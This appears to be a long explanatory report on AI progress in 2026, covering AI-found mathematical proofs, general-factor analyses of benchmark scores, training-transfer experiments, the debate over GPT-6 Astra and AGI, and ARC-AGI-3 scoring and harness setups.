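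Some AI proofs are less opaque. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through the proof of the weaker Riemann theorem within two weeks of its release. Several researchers have found their own proofs of the faster method for multiplying matrices, and Shpilka (2026) published *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* about three weeks after OpenAI's paper.

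Other papers from October are much harder to follow. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely an efficient algorithm can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for most of her career. Her husband, Scott Aaronson, recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She got usable statements by asking Astra to assemble them from all over the paper.

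Tao thinks mathematicians should give less prestige to being the first to prove something and more to what he calls proof digestion, which includes explaining a result, refereeing it and finding "its right proof rather than its first proof". This would also make disputes over priority less damaging, now that an AI laboratory with thousands of agents can overtake people who have spent a year on a method.

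People chose almost all the problems in this record and had usually stated them precisely decades earlier, so the record shows little about whether models can pick good problems. How to credit the results is also unsettled. OpenAI says that naming a human author on a proof that an AI system generated entirely would misrepresent both the system's part and the nature of human work. Khanna and his co-authors followed much the same principle by saying plainly where their ideas came from. The principle is harder to apply to Alpöge's collaboration with Claude, or to the September effort, where staff moved ideas between groups of agents but the agents came up with them.

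### A general model, or an unusually checkable subject?

On one reading of this record, general models have transformed mathematics. Systems built only for proofs lost their lead to models that also write software and draft contracts. The same kind of model succeeded in number theory, geometry, fluid dynamics and the theory of computation, a wider range than almost any mathematician covers. Engineers did not have to build a separate prover for each field, although Drexler might have expected in 2019 that they would.

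On another reading, mathematics is a special case because a program can check its proofs easily and almost without error. That suits reinforcement learning and makes a low success rate acceptable. A model that fully solves 6% of the problems it tries is very useful if a program can pick out the successes. If experts had to read 4,000 plausible manuscripts to find the 234 good ones, many would decide it wasn't worth the trouble.

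The evidence doesn't fully support either reading. General models have done well without Lean. The 2025 Olympiad model and the First Proof model both wrote in prose. In October, 58% of the results had no complete Lean proof, and OpenAI withdrew only three in the first few days. So the models, or the people screening their work, can recognise a good proof fairly reliably without a formal check. But a few days is a short time to look for errors in hundreds of papers, and OpenAI misjudged a proof in February. According to Aaronson, as of November 20 nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.

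These cases also involve checking only after a model has finished. They don't show how much the models learned from checkable problems during training, and the laboratories publish little about this.

Another advantage of mathematics is that a model can attempt a problem thousands of times without growing a crystal, recruiting a patient or waiting for a machine to be built, and a failed attempt wastes only computation. So far, the gains have stayed mostly within mathematics. Leech and colleagues see no practical use for the weaker Riemann theorem, whereas biologists began using AlphaFold's structures almost immediately.

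This suggests that the models could work in so many branches of mathematics because they are general, and that much of the gain came from how easy mathematics is to check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making AI better at building AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Williams thinks models that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because a planner can't try many versions of the same wedding and keep the best.

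## Do abilities rise together? Benchmark correlations and training experiments

General-purpose models now draft contracts, write software and prove theorems. A single underlying ability, such as skill at reasoning, may help with all of these jobs, or developers may have trained the models for each kind of work separately. If there is a single ability, a model that gets better at mathematics should also get better at law and medicine, even if developers have neglected those fields. Otherwise developers will have to work on each field in turn.

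Researchers have compared the benchmark scores of many models to see whether models that do well on one test also do well on others. They have also trained models in one subject and tested them in others, which gives better evidence of cause and effect.

### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. The usual measure is a correlation, a number that is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Spearman proposed that a single quantity, "general intelligence" or g, accounted for the positive correlations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one dimension typically captures 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

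Psychologists agree about this pattern much more than about its cause. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that every test draws on a sample of many small abilities, and that scores correlate because the samples overlap. If two tests each depend equally on ten small, unrelated abilities and share seven of them, their scores will correlate at 0.7 even though no general ability exists. According to a more recent theory, mutualism, abilities help one another develop, as reading helps a child learn history. A general factor, one statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation, would appear in the scores whichever theory was right.

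### How principal component analysis works

Principal component analysis measures how much of the variation in a set of scores a single dimension can capture. Suppose a teacher plots each pupil's mark in French against their mark in German. If the marks correlate strongly, the points form a long, thin cloud, and a pupil's position along its length predicts both marks fairly well. The method finds the direction of that length, and works for any number of subjects.

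The analyst first rescales every test so that the average score is 0 and the variance, the average squared distance from that average, is 1, so the total variance of n tests is n. The first component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across test-takers, where the squared weights must add up to 1.

If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, the best weights are equal, each 1/√n. Adding up the n scores without weights gives a variance of n + n(n − 1)r, because each score contributes its own variance of 1 and each pair contributes r twice. Multiplying by the squared weight, 1/n, reduces this to 1 + (n − 1)r. Dividing by the total variance gives the first component's share:

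share = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For five tests that all correlate at 0.875, the share is 4.5/5, or 90%. If the five tests were unrelated, it would still be 20%. For a given correlation, the share falls as tests are added. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 60% for five tests but 51% for 40, so a high percentage from a few tests is less impressive than it looks.

Correlations in real data are never all equal, and small samples produce some by chance. Researchers therefore often use parallel analysis, which compares the components in their data with those from random data of the same size.

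### General factors in AI benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number for each model, much as an IQ test does for people. The group developed the method Epoch AI uses for the index with researchers from Google DeepMind, who also funded the work. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the basic formula:

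predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If α is 0.1 and D is 140, a model at 130 should score 27%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score 73%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit the real scores.

The formula's assumption that one number per model is enough is a good approximation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the index, which then covered 39 benchmarks, predicted individual scores closely. In a principal component analysis of the underlying data, the first component captured about half the variance, and the main benchmarks all had similar positive weights on it. Many scores were missing, so the analyst filled the gaps with estimates from similar cases.

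Other researchers have found a stronger general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed ten benchmarks using factor analysis, a related method that focuses on the variation tests share. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used twelve benchmarks taken from a public leaderboard in July 2026, including four that imitate paid work.

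| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those in the index from 2023 or later | About 50% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Zhu's 96 entries include some models more than once, at different thinking-time settings. The average correlation between Zhu's benchmarks was 0.79. The formula predicts a share of 81% for that correlation, which is close to the actual figure.

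Correlations between benchmark scores are nearly as strong across subjects as within them. In its benchmark data, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between tests of different kinds. These correlations make it possible to predict unmeasured scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) assembled results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with more than three quarters of the scores missing. A method that described each model with only two numbers predicted held-back scores with a median error of 4.6 percentage points.

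A general factor describes differences between models and doesn't measure how much any of them can do. If every model scored zero on a test of some skill, that test would add nothing to the analysis. The samples also consist almost entirely of general-purpose models. AlphaFold would fail nearly every benchmark in the Epoch index, and including many systems like it would weaken the correlations. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

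### How release dates and training data create a general factor

Newer models tend to be better at everything, and this alone can produce a general factor. Suppose release date accounts for 60% of the variation on each of five tests and nothing else connects them. Every pair of tests then correlates at 0.6, and the first component captures 68% of the variance. Krakauer found that release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation on each of five tests, so this example is realistic.

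Researchers can subtract the trend and analyse how far each model is above or below the level expected for its date. When Krakauer did this, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's analysis, the main factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. That drop of about 15 points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. In both analyses, the general factor was smaller without the trend but still large.

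Subtracting the effect of release date can remove real improvements in newer models, as Zhu points out. It can also leave in the effect of model size, because models released in the same month differ greatly in size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) concludes that the dominant factor in an earlier set of models appears to be a proxy for their size.

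Shared training data has a similar effect. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text. A model trained on more of this text is exposed to more chemistry, law and computer code, so it will improve in all three even if nothing it learns about chemistry helps with law. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at and can work on many of them at once.

### Has the general factor weakened since 2024?

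Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell as developers began to take different approaches, such as building models that reason at length before they answer. The evidence comes from four tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, harder mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
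| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The samples are very small. Four models are too few even for parallel analysis, and Krakauer treats the last figure as descriptive. Saturation could also explain some of the fall. Once leading models score close to full marks on a test, the remaining differences between them are partly noise, which lowers correlations. When Krakauer pooled all the models released up to each date, the first component stayed above 90% throughout, but pooling also brings back the effect of release dates.

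Krakauer also takes the scores as a sign that models gain some skills at the expense of others. After the first component was removed from five tests, seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative, and the average was −0.24. But the method produces roughly this average whether or not there is a real trade-off. The five tests had almost equal weights, so removing the first component was nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. A model that is above its average on one test must be below it on another. With five tests of equal variance, the average correlation must then be −0.25.

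Scores on hard mathematics still correlated with scores on graduate-level science (0.59), and scores on school arithmetic with scores on writing short programs (0.53). This suggests that models have some narrower strengths besides the general one, though the data cover only 19 models.

### People and models on the same scales

The general factor among AI models may be quite different from the one among people. In 2026, researchers added nine levels of human skill to the Epoch index, from an average person to a committee of experts, but could not fit people and models onto a single scale. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while the opposite is true of many models.

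The researchers therefore used four scales: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-and-answer tests. By the end of August 2026, the best models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge, though those tests mostly measure recall across a whole field. The models were roughly level with a skilled generalist at practical tasks. They were probably better than an average person at abstract puzzles but worse than the experts.

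These placements depend heavily on assumptions, because only 6% of the possible scores existed. The researchers had to assume, for example, that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything. Even with such assumptions, four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently.

Haznitrama and colleagues compared people and models more directly, using tests adapted from neuropsychology on ten models from 2025. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid searching the same empty box twice. Eleven people averaged 0.98 out of 1 when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The models always had that record, but several still scored close to zero on the harder version with images. In one comparison, pairing the images with a written description that added no new information raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99.

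The combined results on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks. But one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09 with that average. With ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is weak evidence that the puzzles measure a separate ability. It is still a reason to check which tests an analysis includes before accepting that a single factor covers all abilities.

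### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI's analysis also found a second, smaller component. Its largest positive weights were on tests in which a model works as an agent, for instance by operating a computer, and its negative weights were on vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". GPT-5 was at the other end. The component was only borderline significant when compared with random data.

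The analysis offers two possible reasons why one dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, many separate abilities each take their own work to improve, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

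Benchmark scores look much the same whether AI models have one shared ability or a separate ability for each subject. Suppose one company spends $1 million on each of law, coding and medicine, a second spends $2 million on each, and a third spends $3 million on each, and that money spent on one subject doesn't improve the other two. The third company's model will come first in all three subjects and the first company's model will come last, so the scores will correlate almost perfectly. They would also correlate this way if all the money had gone into one shared ability. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to spend the money on law alone and check whether the coding and medicine scores rise too.

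Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. It gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training material, such as practice environments for particular industries. Developers would have little reason to buy this material if improving one ability improved everything. But they might still buy it even if there were a good deal of transfer, where training on one kind of task improves performance on another.

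The answer affects how long broad progress can last. In the contingent world, Epoch AI writes, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." AI could still become very general, but only as long as investors kept paying for the work. In the deep world, some of the improvement in neglected fields would need no separate funding.

The truth could easily lie between these two extremes. For example, reading helps with both law and medicine, but knowing the dose of a drug helps only with medicine.

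### Training on one subject and testing on others

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning, mostly on verifiable tasks. They compared 18 open models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), with the models they had started from. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, coding and subjects such as medicine, law and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

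Individual models varied widely around these averages. Twelve of the 18 got worse outside their training subjects, three of them by more than 23 points, but one model improved by 24 points. Eight got worse even in the subjects they had trained on, so some of the losses may come from poor training rather than any general limit on transfer.

Hu and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems from a different area: mathematics, coding, or knowledge-based subjects. No copy improved significantly on the other two areas taken together. Training on mathematics did help with coding, but neither mathematics nor coding training helped with law, medicine or finance. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains transfer between tasks with similar patterns of reasoning, such as a fixed sequence of logical steps.

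In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) got much better transfer from mathematics. They trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics. One was trained to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. The other was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. The table gives average scores on groups of four tests.

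| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The second group includes coding, science and planning, and the third includes following instructions and answering questions about a conversation. (The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but its four individual scores average 51.0.)

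One planning benchmark accounts for much of the improvement in other reasoning. The original model scored 10.7 on it, and both trained versions scored over 65. Without that benchmark, reinforcement learning on mathematics still raised the average for other reasoning from 36.6 to 46.2, while imitation raised it only to 37.5.

The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the difference to on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own attempts instead of from another model's answers. Reinforcement learning is normally on-policy, but supervised training also transfers when it is done this way. A model was already fairly likely to write its own attempts, so learning from them should disturb the rest of the network less. This fits the earlier experiment with four subjects, in which reinforcement learning made much smaller adjustments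 than imitation did.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Both groups used reinforcement learning on mathematics, but Huan and colleagues found gains outside mathematics, while Hu and colleagues found losses. The starting models probably explain much of this difference. Huan and colleagues began with a base model, which had not yet had the usual training in answering questions and reasoning step by step. Practice at mathematics could teach it those habits, which are useful in almost every subject. Hu and colleagues' main model had already learned to reason from a larger model's solutions, so it had fewer general habits left to learn.

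Another run by Hu and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave the same mathematics training to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained to follow instructions but not specifically to reason. It gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, whereas the model already trained to reason gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. The two models also differ in size and design, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

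The studies also used different tests. Hu and colleagues measured transfer to law, medicine and finance, where a model often needs facts it can't work out by reasoning. Huan and colleagues included more tasks that depend on logical steps.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Reinforcement learning is much cheaper on verifiable tasks, so it would be very useful if the gains carried over to open-ended ones. Yin, Fu and colleagues tested whether they do in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), using two base models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

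Yin and colleagues varied the training questions and the scoring method separately, whereas earlier comparisons had changed both at once. Each run used 5,000 questions, either from mathematics, a range of academic subjects, or ordinary conversation. The score came either from a program that checked the final answer or from a reward model, a second AI trained to predict which responses people prefer. The table shows results for the smaller model.

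| Training questions | Scored by | Mathematics | Coding | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on conversation improved mathematics 93% as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics with checked answers improved conversation only 45% as much as training on conversation did. The larger model showed the same asymmetry. Adding more questions with checkable answers doesn't seem to close the gap, since another model trained on 46 times as many, from many subjects, scored only 30.3 in conversation.

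The reward model may partly explain the surprising finding that training on conversation makes a model better at mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to recognise correct and well-reasoned answers. If so, the conversation training also taught some reasoning indirectly. Training on only a thousand conversation questions raised the mathematics score from 71.6 to 76.4, and so few questions can't have taught the model much mathematics. More likely, the model had picked up the mathematics while learning to predict text, and the later training made it use that knowledge more reliably.

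If so, these experiments test only part of the deep explanation. They show that a small amount of later training can improve how a model uses its existing knowledge in many subjects. They provide much less evidence about whether learning new mathematics helps a model learn new law, because all the models had already been trained on a lot of text about both.

The conversation scores are also a limited measure of open-ended work. An AI judge compared each response with one from another model. A second judge ranked the models in the same order but scored them all much lower, giving the model trained on conversation 21.9 instead of 61.2. Writing a single reply that a judge prefers is also very different from choosing a research question or managing a project for months.

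### Evidence from larger models

All of these experiments used small open models. Leading commercial models are much larger and learn from many more subjects, and transfer could improve with size. Hu and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same families and found no sign of this. The larger models gained more in their training subjects than outside them. But the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, barely changed in either, so it provides little evidence about whether successful training would transfer at that size.

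Benchmark scores give some indirect evidence about the leading models. Zhu tested whether a model's results on eleven benchmarks could predict its result on a twelfth. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid office work, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation. Describing each model with three numbers instead of one raised this to 81%. The improvement disappeared with some other prediction methods, and where it did appear, it also appeared for most of the academic benchmarks. These four benchmarks therefore seem to measure mostly the same skill as the others, at least across the models on the leaderboard Zhu used.

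Claude's history is harder to interpret. The weakness at advanced mathematics that helped to define Claudiness did not last. In November 2026 Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and Anthropic released the proof of VP ≠ VNP that an internal version of Claude had found. These results alone fit both a deep world, where better general reasoning would have been enough to produce them, and a contingent world, where Anthropic would have had to invest in mathematics specifically.

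Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that developers have not trained them for, and seeing whether the scores still follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it.

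## OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra begins the AGI era

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model might turn out to mark the arrival of AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Android Authority reports that OpenAI isn't officially calling the model AGI, though Brockman personally thinks "we're there".

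Brockman once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment, but now thinks it has come in bits and pieces. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quotes him as saying, "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". This claim is so loose that it is very hard to refute, but the evidence behind it is more specific.

### OpenAI's evidence

Brockman emphasised computer use, the ability to operate ordinary software through the screen. In a demonstration, GPT-6 Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while looking for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI says the model can also lay out a circuit board, animate a car's transmission and draft a tax return. Computer use is a reasonable argument for breadth because most desk work is done in software made for people. A model that can use such software can attempt most desk work without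 engineers building a special connection for each job.

OpenAI also published a long list of benchmark results. The table gives a selection, with OpenAI's previous best model and a rival from Anthropic for comparison.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacking software through known flaws) | 100% | 78.5% | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
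| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 57.2% | – | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combination of tests) | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

GPT-6 Astra improved greatly on some tests but barely on the combined index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher. The index is only one way of combining tests, and it may give little weight to computer use. Still, if GPT-6 Astra's general ability makes it AGI, it is hard to explain why Claude Fable 5.1 doesn't qualify too.

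Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers blamed GPT-6 Astra's record scores on heavy prompt optimisation and complained that opaque testing made the model's reliability hard to judge. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also pointed out that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had got early access.

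Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that GPT-6 Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first criticism is odd, because AGI is supposed to match people. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet.

### The Nature comment of February 2026

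Some researchers thought AGI had arrived well before GPT-6 Astra. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026) that the language models of the time already had general intelligence. They started from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can.

They then reject several requirements that people often add. A general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, master every subject, work like the human brain or surpass people. People don't think a chemist lacks general intelligence because she makes mistakes or can't speak Norwegian.

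Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy. In one Turing test, in which judges chat by text and guess who is human, the judges took GPT-4.5 for a person 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual people. The middle level covers performing at gold-medal level in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues concluded that the best models had passed the lower two levels, and they don't require the highest because hardly any person reaches it.

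Chen and colleagues judge machines by the kind of evidence people use to judge each other, and they think this is the right approach for AI. People infer that a colleague understands something from what she says and does, without looking inside her head.

The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, rejects this comparison. People built language models and know that they work by statistically optimising the prediction of the next piece of text. Vannacci argues that this mechanism is enough to explain the models' behaviour without assuming any intelligence, whereas nobody has such an explanation for people. But if this were right, people would lose their claim to intelligence as soon as neuroscientists fully explained the brain. Also, nobody can tell whether a model can prove a particular theorem just from knowing that it predicts text.

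The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better objection in the discussion below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. A huge table could, in principle, list a good reply to every possible message. A machine that looked up its replies there would behave perfectly without being intelligent, so behaviour alone can't define intelligence. Nobody could build such a table, since covering every message of 100 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 would take 10^300 entries. Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter because the example concerns what intelligence means, and he seems to be right. But behaviour on new problems is still the evidence that matters for predicting which problems a machine can solve, whatever one calls the process behind it.

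Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus focus their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, on what the tests can show. Developers may train models on benchmarks or very similar material, and those models can fail when conditions change slightly. In one study they cite, people and models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. Similar scores can therefore conceal differences that show up later, on harder cases.

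Some of their other evidence is weaker. They dismissed AI's mathematical results as quick recombinations of existing techniques, a view that is hard to defend after the proofs of autumn 2026. They also cited an estimate that AI will raise total productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but this concerns the size of AI's economic benefit rather than the range of tasks it can do.

Another disagreement is about how much learning efficiency matters. Models need vastly more text than a child does to learn a language. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength plays just as well as one who took a single year. That is true, but the time each player took also helps predict which of them would learn a new game, such as bridge, faster.

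### ARC-AGI and the efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each task in his test, ARC-AGI, showed a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker had to work out the rule that turned the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. Every task had a different rule, so memorising old tasks was supposed to be useless.

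That protection eventually weakened. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's number codes for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although the prompt had not mentioned the codes. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the successful solutions.

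The third version, launched in March 2026, consists of small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover them by trying things. One game, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Later levels combine the rules from earlier ones. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The foundation keeps most of the games private.

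To score each level, testers divide the human baseline number of actions by the AI's number and square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 earns 25% and one that takes 50 earns 4%. Testers stop the attempt at roughly 50 actions. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, an AI that finishes only the first level, at the human rate, earns 6.7% of the marks.

The best model in March scored 0.5%. A model would get the same score by efficiently finishing the first level in about one game in 13 and nothing else. The table shows later results.

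| Model | Reported | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after the model Brockman was describing, so its results are not evidence about that earlier model. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also stresses that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with the adapted setup.

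### Why the setup changes the score so much

A model plays a game through software that sends it each picture, returns its moves and controls what earlier information it can use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two limits in the standard setup. After every action, the software discarded the model's private reasoning, leaving only its moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest parts. The model therefore had to work out a new plan at every move from an incomplete record.

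OpenAI's adapted setup keeps the reasoning from one move to the next and summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, these changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI's products use the same settings.

Keeping private reasoning may be the less important of the two changes for GPT-6 Astra. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with reasoning effort set to "none", the model still scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, against 35.2% in the standard one. The model should have had little private reasoning to keep at that setting, so much of the gain probably came from handling the game's history better.

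TNW also notes that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% in the adapted setup with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defends reporting both scores. The standard setup tests every company's model the same way, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to manage with it. The adapted setup measures how well a model does with the memory its developer designed for it. The adapted score seems fairer for the narrower question of whether GPT-6 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, because the human players could remember their own thoughts and OpenAI says its settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

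Some other setups do give a model help with the games. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. A setup tuned to particular games would probably fail on others, as this one did, whereas GPT-6 Astra did well on nearly all the private games.

### What a perfect ARC-AGI-3 score means

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the adapted setup, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among people who finished the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. ARC Prize says people can solve all the games, but it included a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished. OpenAI estimates from the logs that the average tester would score 48%. If that figure is for the public games, which are easier than the private ones, GPT-6 Astra probably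 beat the average tester even in the standard setup.

The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers much less, roughly $13 a game plus $5 for each one they finished.

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system able to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Its test counts only the actions taken during a game, not the experience a model gained in training. GPT-6 Astra's training involved more than 100,000 specialised chips. People also bring years of experience to the games, but outsiders can't easily find out whether a developer has trained a model on thousands of similar games.

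Systems built for the benchmark can also do well. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%. The contest used a different set of private games, so the figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. Still, the result means that a high score is evidence of generality only when the same system can also do many unrelated things, as the Astra models can.

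The foundation does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. The foundation's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and players can take their time over each move. Learning to manage a difficult client has none of these features.

### Ten cognitive abilities

Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and colleagues (2025) proposed a much broader test in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they took ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from the results of many human intelligence tests.

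Each ability is worth 10 points, and the total is a percentage. A model earns the points for each ability on narrower tests. General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth two points each: common sense, science, social science, history and culture.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
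| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

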